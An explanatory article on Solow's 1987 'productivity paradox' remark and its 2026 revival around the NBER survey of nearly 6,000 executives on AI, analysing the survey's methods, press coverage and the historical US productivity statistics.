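# The Solow productivity paradox and the 2026 NBER survey of executives on AI

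## Solow's 1987 remark and its return in February 2026

In February 2026 thirteen economists published *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten executives said they had seen no effect of artificial intelligence on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Journalists at the business magazine *Fortune* compared this result with a line that the economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The Solow productivity paradox, named after him, is the pattern in which a new technology spreads widely while measured national productivity growth shows no visible rise.

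Readers can take the comparison as a warning about AI or as a reason for optimism, because US productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, years after Solow's remark.

### A book review in July 1987

Solow made the remark in passing in *We'd Better Watch Out*, a review published in the *New York Times Book Review* on 12 July 1987. He was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and won the Nobel prize in economics that autumn. He was reviewing *Manufacturing Matters: The Myth of the Post-Industrial Economy* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, who directed a research group on the international economy at the University of California, Berkeley.

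Most of the review concerns trade. Solow accepted the book's main thesis that the United States could not become a pure service economy, because it needed too many foreign goods and had too few services to sell in exchange. The country would keep making things, but it was unclear whether it could do so while paying high wages. That would require matching or beating Japan, South Korea and West Germany in productivity, quality and design. Solow had less patience with the book's account of what had gone wrong in American industry. He complained that its authors dressed up truisms as hypotheses and professed confidence about things nobody could know.

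Solow faulted Cohen and Zysman for one "cop-out" in particular. They believed that a revolution in manufacturing, which they called programmable automation, had arrived and that American firms had failed to exploit it. But they wrote that they did not need to show a break in the pattern of productivity growth, since any break would depend on how effectively firms used the new machines. Solow read this as embarrassment. Everyone felt that a technological revolution had taken place, he wrote, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan. His famous sentence comes next, and the following paragraph is about the education of engineers.

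Solow was discussing factory automation, and he was criticizing an argument that its authors had shielded from the evidence. In the review, he did not explain the slowdown, predict that it would end, or use the word "paradox".

Triplett (1999), in *Economic Statistics, the New Economy, and the Productivity Slowdown*, drew attention to the rarely quoted sentence just before Solow's famous one. That sentence is about what "everyone feels". Triplett read it as expressing a belief that productivity must have risen, given all the other signs of change, more than a belief that computers in particular had raised it. On that reading, the puzzle is partly about impressions, which can be wrong.

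Other economists turned Solow's remark into a paradox. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the economic historian David (2000) calls the remark "offhand" and recalls that "almost overnight" economists were treating the contrast it drew as the leading economic puzzle of the late twentieth century. Since 1989, David had explained the puzzle by arguing that the economy was going through a long and costly transition to a new way of working. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, sorts the explanations into seven positions, one of which is that there was no paradox.

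Triplett also separated two questions that the remark combines. One is why output did not grow faster as firms bought more computers. The other is whether computers would end the general slowdown in productivity growth that had begun around 1973, and he thought the remark resonated because of this larger worry. Zvi Griliches, another economist of technology, whom Triplett quotes as a dissenter, wanted to keep the two questions separate. He said the slowdown was a problem, "but not a computer problem". By 2000, US growth had risen again and Solow had conceded that his line was out of date.

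### Two measures of productivity

Solow could have meant either of two main productivity statistics, and a technology can appear in one but not the other. Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which US statisticians have usually called multifactor productivity, is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not account for. A hypothetical furniture workshop shows the difference.

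| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs made | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
| Hours worked | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
| Machines | 10 | 12 | +20% |

Labour productivity rises from 0.5 to 0.55 chairs an hour, or 10%. But the workers also had more machines, and TFP takes that into account. Suppose that wages make up 70% of the workshop's costs and machines 30%. Economists weight the growth of each input by its share of costs and subtract the result from the growth of output:

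TFP growth = 10% − (0.7 × 0%) − (0.3 × 20%) = 4%

Six of the ten percentage points came from extra machines, and four from something else, perhaps a better layout of the shop floor. If the workshop had made only 1,060 chairs in the second year, labour productivity would still have risen by 6%, but TFP would not have grown. If the two new machines were computers, their effect would then show up in labour productivity but not in TFP.

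Triplett thought Solow must have meant TFP, though he added that labour productivity had also slowed after 1973. The distinction matters for the 2026 coverage, where TFP forecasts appear next to labour productivity figures, often with both called "productivity". The executives in the NBER survey answered a question about a third measure, sales per employee.

People might expect computers to be a guide to AI because both may be general-purpose technologies. Such a technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions; electricity is the standard example. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have all three features, and write that such technologies add to national productivity growth for many years. If AI is a general-purpose technology like the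 computer, the computer's slow start is relevant evidence. However, there are few such technologies, and they differ in many other ways.

### How the remark came back

The 2026 revival of Solow's remark began on Saturday 14 February, when Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published a short note titled *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*. He quoted Solow and adapted the line: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." He saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, nor in the profit margins or expected earnings of large American companies outside the seven biggest technology stocks. He wrote that the gains might follow a J-curve, arriving after a delay, but that they also might not.

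Slok also said that computer makers in the 1980s could charge high prices until rivals caught up, whereas competition among the builders of large language models was pushing the price to users towards zero. He concluded that the value of AI to the economy would depend on how different sectors used it. Cohen and Zysman had said nearly the same of programmable automation, in the passage that Solow called a cop-out. The claim may well be true, but productivity figures cannot be used to test it until someone says how much growth a given amount of use should produce, and by when.

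*Fortune* covered the note the same day in *AI is everywhere except in the data* (Ma, 2026), which added some modest official and academic forecasts, including the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that AI would add 0.1 percentage point a year to TFP growth. But the article also reported that the Labor Department had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace. More output from barely more workers means higher output per worker, so the data might soon show a rise in productivity. Neither Slok nor Ma mentioned the executive survey.

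Three days later, on 17 February, Rogelberg (2026) brought the comparison between the survey and Solow's paradox to a wide audience in the *Fortune* article *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment*. She presented the survey as a sign that history was repeating itself, and recalled that productivity growth had fallen from 2.9% to 1.1% a year after 1973. She also noted that 374 companies in the S&P 500 share index had mentioned AI in calls with investors, most of them in wholly positive terms.

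According to her headline, the survey had prompted economists to revive the paradox. But the economist she quoted reviving it was Slok, whose note showed no sign of drawing on the survey. He was writing about national data and company accounts, whereas the survey collected executives' judgements of their own firms.

On the sceptical side, Rogelberg also quoted Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, who had estimated a productivity gain of 0.5% over ten years and called it "disappointing" compared with the industry's promises, though better than zero. She cited a ManpowerGroup survey of nearly 14,000 workers in 19 countries, in which regular use of AI rose by 13% in 2025 while confidence in it fell by 18%. By contrast, she also cited a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis report that estimated cumulative excess productivity growth of 1.9% since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The two productivity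 estimates contradict each other less than they seem to, because Acemoglu was forecasting AI's effect, while the St. Louis figure covers growth that has already happened, whatever its cause.

Rogelberg's article was more divided than its headline. She granted that "this productivity pattern could reverse", as it had in the 1990s, and cited two economists who saw signs of a change. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, had argued in the *Financial Times* that strong output and weak hiring pointed to a productivity surge, and estimated that US productivity grew 2.7% in 2025. Mohamed El-Erian, a former head of the investment firm Pimco, also saw output and employment becoming less closely linked, partly because of AI. She closed with Slok's view that a later surge would depend on how much value companies got from the technology.

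In late March, John Graham of Duke University and his co-authors used the word "paradox" in a different sense in a second survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). They reported "a productivity paradox" among American firms, where executives perceived larger gains from AI than their revenue and employment figures implied. Fortune (2026) covered the result on 26 March and gave the average perceived gain as 1.8% in 2025. These perceived gains are hard to reconcile with *Firm Data on AI*, in which most executives perceived none.

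On 19 April, *Fortune* reissued its February article as *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026), with a slightly different headline and two added studies. A Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American workers found that their self-rated productivity dropped once they used four or more AI tools. A Stanford study of web browsing in 200,000 households found that generative AI made online chores such as travel planning at least 76% more efficient, and that people spent the saved time with friends or watching television. These gains would not appear in productivity statistics, which cover paid work. *Fortune* updated only some of the time references in the older passages. The April text still refers to "last week's jobs report", which was by then two months old, and to a running estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2025.

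The comparison then spread beyond *Fortune*. In July, an article by Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率* (roughly, why vast spending on AI has failed to raise productivity), linked the survey to what it called the Solow paradox. Gao wrote that over 80% of executives saw no effect, the wording used in the February abstract of *Firm Data on AI*; the figure of nine in ten comes from the March revision. In August, *The cost of being half-hearted in AI*, a TechRadar opinion piece on why AI projects fail to pay off, treated the paradox as something for managers to avoid.

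*Fortune* returned to the theme on 23 October with a commentary by Stephen Messer, *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*. Messer (2026), who has spent ten years building an AI company, wrote that "we are living inside the same paradox now" and predicted that AI would appear in the productivity data within five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers. He treated a productivity surge as certain and was unsure only about when it would come.

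Yotzov and colleagues did not make the comparison themselves. Neither Solow's name nor the word "paradox" appears in the text or reference list of the March revision. In the introduction, they write that some observers think AI will transform work with unprecedented speed, and that this view "argues for caution in forming predictions grounded mainly in historical analogies". They instead asked executives what they expected at their own firms.

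Nicholas Bloom of Stanford, a member of the survey team, told Yicai that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet all had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years. Brent Meyer of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, also on the team, co-wrote a column with McClure, Sparks and colleagues that invokes Solow's paradox, but it is about a different executive survey. It was journalists who linked this survey to the 1987 remark, which they took from Apollo's economist.

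### Three claims in one comparison

People who apply Solow's line to AI usually claim that AI is everywhere, that it doesn't show up in the productivity statistics, and that history suggests productivity will surge later. Each claim could be true or false without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

"Everywhere" can mean that many firms use AI or that they use it a great deal. The survey supports the first sense, since 69% of firms use some form of AI, but gives little support to the second. The executives' own use averages 1.5 hours a week, and Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Rogelberg's count of companies that mention AI to investors measures how many talk about it, not how much they use it. Economists had the same doubt about computers, and it is the first of the seven positions Triplett lists. If many firms use AI but use it lightly,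 the missing growth is expected and not a paradox.

The claim that a technology is missing from the productivity statistics is about national figures, so executives' answers can support it only indirectly. It is also the claim most likely to go out of date. When Solow made his remark in 1987, productivity growth had slowed for more than a decade. By 2026 it had recently risen on several measures, and commentators disagreed about the cause. Brynjolfsson credits AI with part of the rise, while Carollo and colleagues think the rise probably reflects forces that predate the spread of generative AI.

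The expectation of a later surge comes from what happened after Solow wrote, not from Solow himself, and it relies heavily on that single episode. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, points out that the computer age brought the only burst of US productivity growth since the 1970s, and that it was short. He expects less from AI, arguing that it automates a different kind of work and creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. David had argued for ten years that the gains from computers were merely late, but even he did not think a delay guaranteed later gains. He warned that firms in such a transition can spend years on methods that lead nowhere, and that no market mechanism makes the recovery automatic.

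## What the executives were asked and what they answered

*Firm Data on AI* combines four existing business surveys. Central banks run the American, British and German surveys, and Macquarie University in Sydney runs the Australian one. Each survey repeatedly questions the same panel of firms. The four teams asked their panels the same set of questions about AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Questions about the previous three years therefore covered roughly the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

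### The four panels

| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty | Decision Maker Panel | Bundesbank Online Panel – Firms | Business Outlook Scenarios Survey |
| Run by | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | Bank of England | Deutsche Bundesbank | Macquarie University |
| Started | 2014 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
| Firms answering on AI | about 1,100 | about 2,000 | about 2,700 | about 600 |
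| Dates of AI questions | November 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 | January 2026 | 1–8 December 2025 |
| Weighted by employment | yes | yes | yes | no |

Yotzov and colleagues gave these firm counts in slides for a conference in June 2026. The counts total 6,400, while the paper reports "nearly 6,000" firms, about 2,500 of them German.

The panels differ slightly in the firms they cover. The Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty* covers every US region and every industry except agriculture and government. The British panel includes only firms with ten or more employees, while the German panel, sampled from the national business register, includes firms with a single employee.

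In the United States and Britain, recruiters telephone executives to confirm their identity and employer before moving them to an online panel. Nobody is paid for answering. Yotzov and colleagues regard this as a strength, because earlier research found that impostors can make up to 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of narrow groups. For the Australian panel, they rely on checks for falsified answers.

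In the three central-bank panels, a firm's answer counts in proportion to its number of employees, so a company with 1,000 workers counts as much as a hundred companies with ten workers each. "89% of firms" therefore means something closer to "firms that employ 89% of the workers". This weighting raises the figures for AI use because large firms use AI more. In a US Census Bureau survey from February 2024, 5% of businesses used AI, and those businesses employed 9% of workers.

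Yotzov and colleagues weight each country in the four-country averages by its number of responses, not by the size of its economy. By the counts in the table, Germany makes up about 42% of the responses and the United States about 17%, although well over half of the workers in the four countries are American. German firms expect the least from AI, so this weighting lowers the headline forecasts.

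It also affects the paper's estimate that AI will mean 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. The paper gets that number by applying the average expected fall in employment, 0.7%, to the 250 million people who work in the four countries. But more than 150 million of them are in the United States, where executives expect a fall of 1.19%, or about 1.8 million jobs in that country alone.

### The question and its five answers

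The central question was how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected "the volume of sales per employee in your business" over the past three years. Executives chose one of five answers, and Yotzov and colleagues then assigned each answer a number to calculate averages.

| Answer | Value in the averages |
|---|---|
| Large positive effect (more than 5%) | +7.5% |
| Small positive effect (less than 5%) | +2.5% |
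| No impact | 0% |
| Small negative effect (less than 5%) | −2.5% |
| Large negative effect (more than 5%) | −7.5% |

A matching question asked about the number of employees. Executives then answered both again for the next three years.

The survey defines AI broadly. Executives picked the technologies their business was using from a list, and a firm counted as an AI user if its executive picked at least one. Text generation with large language models was the most common, at 41% of firms. About 30% used machine learning to process data, about 30% created visual content with AI, and 20% used machine learning to process images. The list also included robotics (9%) and autonomous vehicles (3%).

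This breadth may partly explain why the survey found so much more AI use than some others. The Atlanta Fed's panel put the share of US firms using AI at 78% in November 2025, while the Census Bureau's survey put it at 18% a month later. Weighting explains some of the gap. The choice of respondent may also contribute, since Yotzov and colleagues note that the people who fill in the Census Bureau's form are typically not executives and may not know what their firm uses. The claim that AI is "everywhere" therefore depends heavily on which survey is used.

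### Results by country

The table gives the main results from the March revision. The last row converts the three-year forecasts into yearly rates.

| | All | US | UK | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 69% | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% |
| No effect on productivity, past 3 years | 89% | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% |
| No effect on employment, past 3 years | over 90% | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% |
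| Average effect on productivity, past 3 years | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% |
| Average effect on employment, past 3 years | 0.00% | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% |
| Expected effect on productivity, next 3 years | +1.44% | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% |
| Expected effect on employment, next 3 years | −0.68% | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% |
| Expected productivity gain per year | 0.48% | 0.74% | 0.62% | 0.29% | 0.31% |

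The 89% of firms that reported no effect on productivity include firms that do not use AI, which were unlikely to report one. If only AI users reported an effect, the 11% of firms that did so make up about 16% of users. Even then, executives at roughly five in six AI-using firms had noticed no change in productivity.

The average gain of 0.29% comes almost entirely from this 11%, whose own gains average about 2.6% over three years. In Britain the gains were largest in information and communications, at 0.8%, and in professional and scientific services, at 0.5%, while construction firms reported none.

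Across the four countries, reported gains do not rise with AI use. American firms use AI the most but report some of the smallest gains, and the largest gains are reported by Australian firms, which use it the least. Four countries are too few to support a conclusion, and the Australian panel is the smallest and the only unweighted one.

In Britain, more productive firms are more likely to use AI, and so are firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025. A firm whose productivity grew ten percentage points faster than another's was about two percentage points more likely to use AI. AI may have made these firms more productive, or firms that were already doing well may have been quicker to try it.

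Executives expect AI to raise productivity five times as much over the next three years as it did over the last three, and American executives expect more than nine times as much. The overall gain would rise from about 0.1% a year to about 0.5%. British executives expect about 0.6% a year. *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*, an interview published by the financial news service MNI, compares the British figure with the Bank of England's February 2026 forecast for potential productivity growth from all sources, which was 0.5% in 2024–25, rising to 0.8% by 2028. If the executives are right about AI, either the Bank's forecast is too low or almost nothing else will raise British productivity.

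Sales per employee can rise because sales grow or because employment falls, and executives in different countries expect different mixes of the two. British executives forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.86% and cut employment by 1.36%, which implies only 0.5% more output. German executives expect a smaller productivity gain, but their forecasts imply a larger increase in output, 0.81%, because they expect to keep nearly all their workers. Yotzov and colleagues calculated these output figures, including the overall 0.8% in their abstract, by adding the executives' forecasts for productivity and employment, not by using direct forecasts of output.

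### How answers in bands become averages

The paper's averages look precise, but they depend on the numbers that Yotzov and colleagues gave to each answer. For productivity over the next three years, 25% of firms expected a small gain, 12% a large gain and 60% no effect:

(0.25 × 2.5%) + (0.12 × 7.5%) = 0.625% + 0.9% = 1.525%

The remaining 3% or so expected a loss. If they all expected a small one, the average falls to 1.45%, almost exactly the published 1.44%.

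More than half of that average comes from the 12% of firms in the top band, which has no upper limit. The average would be about 1.75% if executives at those firms expected gains of 10%, but under 1.3% if they expected 6%. The lower band is uncertain too, because an executive who expected a 1% gain would have given the same answer as one who expected 4%.

The same method produced the widely quoted 1.5 hours of AI use a week. Executives said how often they personally used AI in a typical working week: 28% not at all, 41% up to an hour, 24% between one and five hours, and 7% more than five. Yotzov and colleagues counted these answers as 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours:

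(0.28 × 0) + (0.41 × 0.5) + (0.24 × 3) + (0.07 × 7.5) = 1.45 hours

Heavy users pull this average up. The 7% of executives in the top group account for more than a third of the hours, while 69% use AI for an hour or less, or not at all.

Use also varies by job. In the British panel, 15% of chief executives used AI for more than five hours a week, compared with 3% of finance chiefs. The same arithmetic gives averages of about 2.1 hours for chief executives and 1.2 for finance chiefs, so the overall figure depends partly on which executives answer the survey.

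### What employees said

In December 2025 the researchers also put the questions about AI's effects to about 3,000 American employees, through a monthly survey of US residents aged 20 to 64. They reweighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, education and earnings.

| | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on productivity, past 3 years | +0.24% | +0.49% |
| Effect on employment, past 3 years | −0.09% | +0.33% |
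| Expected effect on productivity, next 3 years | +2.25% | +0.92% |
| Expected effect on employment, next 3 years | −1.19% | +0.45% |

Employees thought AI had already raised productivity by twice as much as executives did, but over the next three years they expected less than half the gain that executives forecast. They also expected AI to add jobs at their firms, while executives expected it to cut them. Executives make the hiring decisions and see the budgets, so their employment forecasts probably deserve more weight. It is harder to say who judges past productivity better, because employees may notice time savings their managers miss, but few will know their employer's sales per worker.

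Employees reported using generative AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, and a separate survey of about 2,000 British employees found an average of about two hours. The question asked about generative AI in the previous week and was worded differently from the one for executives, so the small gap between executives and employees may not reflect a real difference in use.

### The paper and its headlines

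Many of the respondents were not chief executives, although *Fortune* referred to "thousands of CEOs" in its headline. In the British panel, averaged over 2017 to 2025, 64.4% were chief financial officers and only 13.8% were chief executives. Among 2,000 British firms, that would be fewer than 300 chief executives. The Bank of England's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2026) describes the panel as a survey of chief financial officers. The Australian survey is also aimed at senior financial decision makers, and about 30% of the American respondents held none of the senior posts that the paper lists.

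Finance chiefs are well placed to know their firm's sales and headcount. But they use AI less than chief executives do, and they may work further from the staff who have started using it.

The 1.5 hours covers executives' personal use of AI, not use across their firms. Yotzov and colleagues treat it as a rough guide to wider adoption, reasoning that executives who use AI can tell their staff to do the same. But a company can run machine learning in its warehouse all day even if its finance director never uses a chatbot. Executives were not asked how intensively their whole firm used AI, a limit that Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge.

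Some news coverage presented executives' opinions as measurements, although the survey question did not mention measurement and an executive could answer it without having measured anything. People Matters, a human-resources news site, wrote that more than 90% of firms had reported "no measurable impact" on employment. AI News (2026) also wrote of "no measurable change", but interpreted the results more hopefully, as a sign that AI was still at an early stage.

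Editors could also choose which half of the results to lead with. *Fortune* announced that AI had had no impact. A month later, the accountancy magazine *FM* reported the same survey under the headline "Businesses foresee productivity gains as AI adoption accelerates". The paper supports both headlines, but neither conveys that executives reported a small average gain and expected a larger one.

The abstract caused some confusion when Yotzov and colleagues replaced "over 80%" with "nine-in-ten". The data had not changed, since the body of the February version already gave 89% for productivity and over 90% for employment.

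The February figure may differ because it counted firms that reported no effect on either productivity or employment. If 89% saw no effect on productivity and about 91% saw none on employment, then between 80% and 89% saw neither. Yotzov and colleagues do not say whether "over 80%" meant this. Both versions stayed in circulation, and the earlier wording also appears in the edition that the Atlanta Fed published in March.

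The March abstract also dropped the claim to be "the first representative international data" on firms' use of AI, and offered "new evidence" instead.

*Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), the NBER's short summary of the paper, reports that about two-thirds of the expected fall in employment would come from reduced hiring. The full paper shows that this result comes only from Britain, an important qualification that the summary omits. The Bank of England set the question for half of the firms it surveyed in January 2026, or one-sixth of the British sample. Of that half, it asked only those that expected AI to reduce their workforce, probably around a hundred firms.

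### What executives can judge

To answer the productivity question, an executive has to compare the firm's sales per employee with what they would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Sales per employee also change when a firm wins a large client, raises its prices or leaves vacancies unfilled, and those changes can easily hide an effect of a fraction of 1%.

Executives who answered "no impact" may therefore often have meant that they noticed none. Strictly, a gain of 0.5% belongs in the "small positive" band, but an executive might well round it down to zero. If every firm in the "no impact" group had gained 0.5%, the average gain for all firms would be about 0.7% instead of 0.29%, even though the survey answers would be the same. Executives could also overstate the gain, since those who have paid for AI may credit it with improvements that had other causes.

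The three-year window makes executives more likely to report small effects. The share of British firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025, when the Bank of England first asked about it, to 71% by the end of that year. Many firms had therefore used AI for only part of the three years, and some for only a few months.

Sales per employee can also move differently from output per hour. A hypothetical British firm has 100 employees and sales of £20 million. It spends £12 million on goods and services from other companies, so its own output is £8 million. The firm then replaces five support staff with an AI service that costs £200,000 a year, the same as their combined wages, and its sales don't change.

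| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 95 | −5% |
| Sales per employee | £200,000 | £210,526 | +5.3% |
| Own output per employee | £80,000 | £82,105 | +2.6% |

The gain is twice as large when measured by sales per employee, as in the survey, because sales include the work the firm now buys from its AI supplier. This measure can also miss real gains. If AI let staff do the same work in 36 hours a week instead of 38, output per hour would rise, but sales per employee would not change.

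Even if every executive answered accurately, the answers would not add up to a measure of national productivity. The panels include only existing firms, so they miss businesses founded to use AI, which Yotzov and colleagues note could also create jobs. Executives were not asked to account for the extra spending that could follow if AI lowers prices or raises wages across the economy.

### How well the authors' checks hold up

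Yotzov and colleagues tested their panels before presenting the AI results. They compared British firms' survey answers on sales and employment with the firms' published accounts and found a very close match, which is good evidence that respondents know the basic facts about their business.

The paper's comparison of the surveys with official national figures is also weaker evidence than it looks. In charts covering about ten years, sales and employment growth in the American and British panels move closely with the official figures, and the paper concludes that the surveys are "accurate and representative". But a note to the charts explains that the survey data were adjusted to match the mean and variance of the official series, so the average level and the size of the swings agree by construction. Only the timing of the ups and downs is real evidence, and it is little help in judging whether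 a panel would measure the size of a small AI effect correctly.

The paper also compares executives' forecasts for the coming year with actual results. It describes the forecasts as accurate and says that they lined up "tightly" with results. Two of its charts plot results against roughly 36,000 sales forecasts and 41,000 employment forecasts, with slopes of 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment. A slope of 0.49 means that when one firm expected its sales to grow ten percentage points faster than another's, they grew about five points faster on average. The forecasts therefore contain information but exaggerate the differences between firms. The charts also plot averages for groups of firms, which hides how far individual forecasts missed.

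A slope describes differences between firms, so it does not justify cutting the expected AI gain of 1.4% in half. The average forecast can be right even when optimists expect too much and pessimists too little. If AI forecasts follow the same pattern, many firms that expect gains above 5% will gain less than they forecast, and some of the 60% that expect no effect will see one.

Company accounts will never show AI's contribution as a separate line, so executives' forecasts of it can't be checked against them, as a sales forecast can be a year later. The researchers can only ask executives again in three years and compare their judgement then with their forecast now.

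### Later results from the British panel

Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the survey every six months. In their June 2026 slides, they scheduled the next round for May to July and planned to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. The first update came in November, when the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) included a new estimate from its own panel. Firms now thought that AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over the past three years, up from 0.29% in the earlier round, as quoted in *Half a per cent in three years*, a commentary for business owners (Heaton, 2026).

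The Bank put AI's contribution at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024 and called the evidence so far "modest". Because the two three-year periods mostly overlap, the increase must reflect either gains in the most recent months or executives taking a more favourable view of the same years.

The new figure also allows a rough test of an older forecast. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5% over the following three years. At an even pace, productivity would have risen by 0.6% to 0.75% by the middle or autumn of 2026. The executives reported a gain of about 0.5% over the whole of the previous three years. Progress is therefore behind an even pace, although the executives never said that the gains would arrive evenly. By the end of 2025, when little of the expected gain had appeared, they had raised their forecast for the next three years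 to 1.9%.

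## The slowdown after 1973 and the revival after 1995

Past productivity growth provides a baseline for judging the size of the executives' forecasts. Rogelberg wrote in *Fortune* that US productivity growth dropped from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% after 1973, and that the years from 1995 to 2005 brought "a 1.5% increase in productivity growth". She named no source for these figures. The 2.9% and the 1.1% match official statistics from the late 1990s, though the 1.1% is now out of date. The 1.5% makes sense only as a rise of 1.5 percentage points.

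### Checking the figures

Triplett's 1998 paper gives the same labour productivity figures, 2.9% and 1.1%, for the same years, and *Fortune* may have taken them from there, directly or indirectly. Triplett credits them to the US Department of Labor, whose Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official productivity figures. One of the releases he cites ran only to 1996, so "after 1973" probably meant 1973 to 1996, which included almost none of the revival.

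Triplett does not name the sector, but 2.9% fits private nonfarm business, which excludes farms, government and non-profit institutions. The slightly broader nonfarm business sector makes up about three-quarters of US output and employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2009). Farm productivity rose quickly after the Second World War, so figures that include farms tend to be higher. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2006) estimated productivity growth of 3.2% a year for the whole business sector in 1949–72.

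The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since revised its figures. Its table *Contributions to labor productivity growth*, which covers private nonfarm business through 2018, still shows average growth of 2.9% in 1948–73. But it now shows 1.5% for 1973–97, and the old figure of 1.1% applies only to 1973–81. Part of the revision probably comes from the national accounts now treating business spending on software and research as investment, which counts as output.

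The record for TFP has changed less. Triplett gave 1.9% a year for 1948–73 and 0.2% afterwards. The current BLS index, in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), implies 1.9% for 1948–73 and 0.3% for 1973–97. (FRED is the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.)

Labor productivity grew by an average of 3.0% a year in 1996–2005, about 1.5 percentage points faster than in the two decades before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth*. *Fortune*'s "1.5% increase in productivity growth" can't be literally true, because it would raise a growth rate of 1.5% to only 1.52%, which is too small a change to call a surge. Readers could also mistake the figure for TFP growth, which happened to be 1.5% a year in 1995–2005.

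| Figure in *Fortune* | What it most likely describes | Later BLS figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9%, 1948–73 | Yearly growth in labour productivity, private nonfarm business | 2.9% |
| 1.1%, after 1973 | The same measure, up to about 1996 | 1.5% (1973–97) |
| "1.5% increase", 1995–2005 | Rise in the yearly growth of labour productivity | About 1.5 percentage points |

### What a percentage point is worth

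A difference of one or two percentage points sounds small, but productivity growth compounds like interest on savings. If output per hour grows at a yearly rate *g*, after *n* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)ⁿ. The time it takes to double is therefore:

years to double = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

At 2.9% a year, output per hour doubles in about 24 years. At 1.1% it takes about 63 years, and at the revised rate of 1.5% about 47. Over a 40-year working life, output per hour would triple at 2.9% but rise by only 55% at 1.1%.

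If growth had stayed at 2.9% after 1973 instead of falling to 1.5%, Americans would have produced 39% more per hour in 1997 than they did:

(1.029 ÷ 1.015)²⁴ = 1.39

Sprague (2021), in *The U.S. productivity slowdown*, made a similar calculation for the years after 2005, when growth fell again. He put the lost output by 2018 at $10.9 trillion, or $95,000 per worker.

### How the choice of years changes the story

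The BLS table divides labour productivity growth into three parts. Capital deepening is the contribution from more capital per hour worked. Labour composition is the contribution from a more skilled and experienced workforce, and TFP growth is what remains.

| Private nonfarm business, % a year | 1948–60 | 1960–73 | 1973–81 | 1981–97 | 1997–2005 | 2005–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
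| Labour composition | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| TFP | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Labour productivity (total) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

A single average for the years after 1973 hides a partial recovery. The worst years were 1973–81, when TFP did not grow. Growth in TFP and labour productivity then picked up, so the recovery had already begun when Solow wrote. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) that labour productivity grew faster in each successive business cycle after the 1973 slowdown, until 2007.

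Solow still had good reason to call growth slow. According to the current index, TFP was only 2.8% higher in 1987 than in 1973, whereas it had risen by 31% in the 14 years before 1973.

The size of the revival also depends on the period it is compared with. Growth in 1997–2005 was 2.2 percentage points faster than in 1973–81, but 1.6 points faster than in 1981–97. Estimates the BLS published in 2006, which cover the whole business sector and put the break at 1995, show a rise of only about one point.

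Some ways of grouping the years hide the break after 1995. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports labour productivity growth of 2.2% a year for 1990–2000 and 2.7% for 2000–07. The first figure averages both halves of the 1990s, so growth appears to rise gradually rather than suddenly.

The revival ended in the mid-2000s. Productivity growth in nonfarm business fell every year, from 4.3% in 2002 to 1.1% in 2006. The 2008 financial crisis can't have started this decline, although it probably made the following years worse. Murray (2017), in *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, found that business-sector productivity growth was 1.9 percentage points lower in 2004–15 than in 1995–2004.

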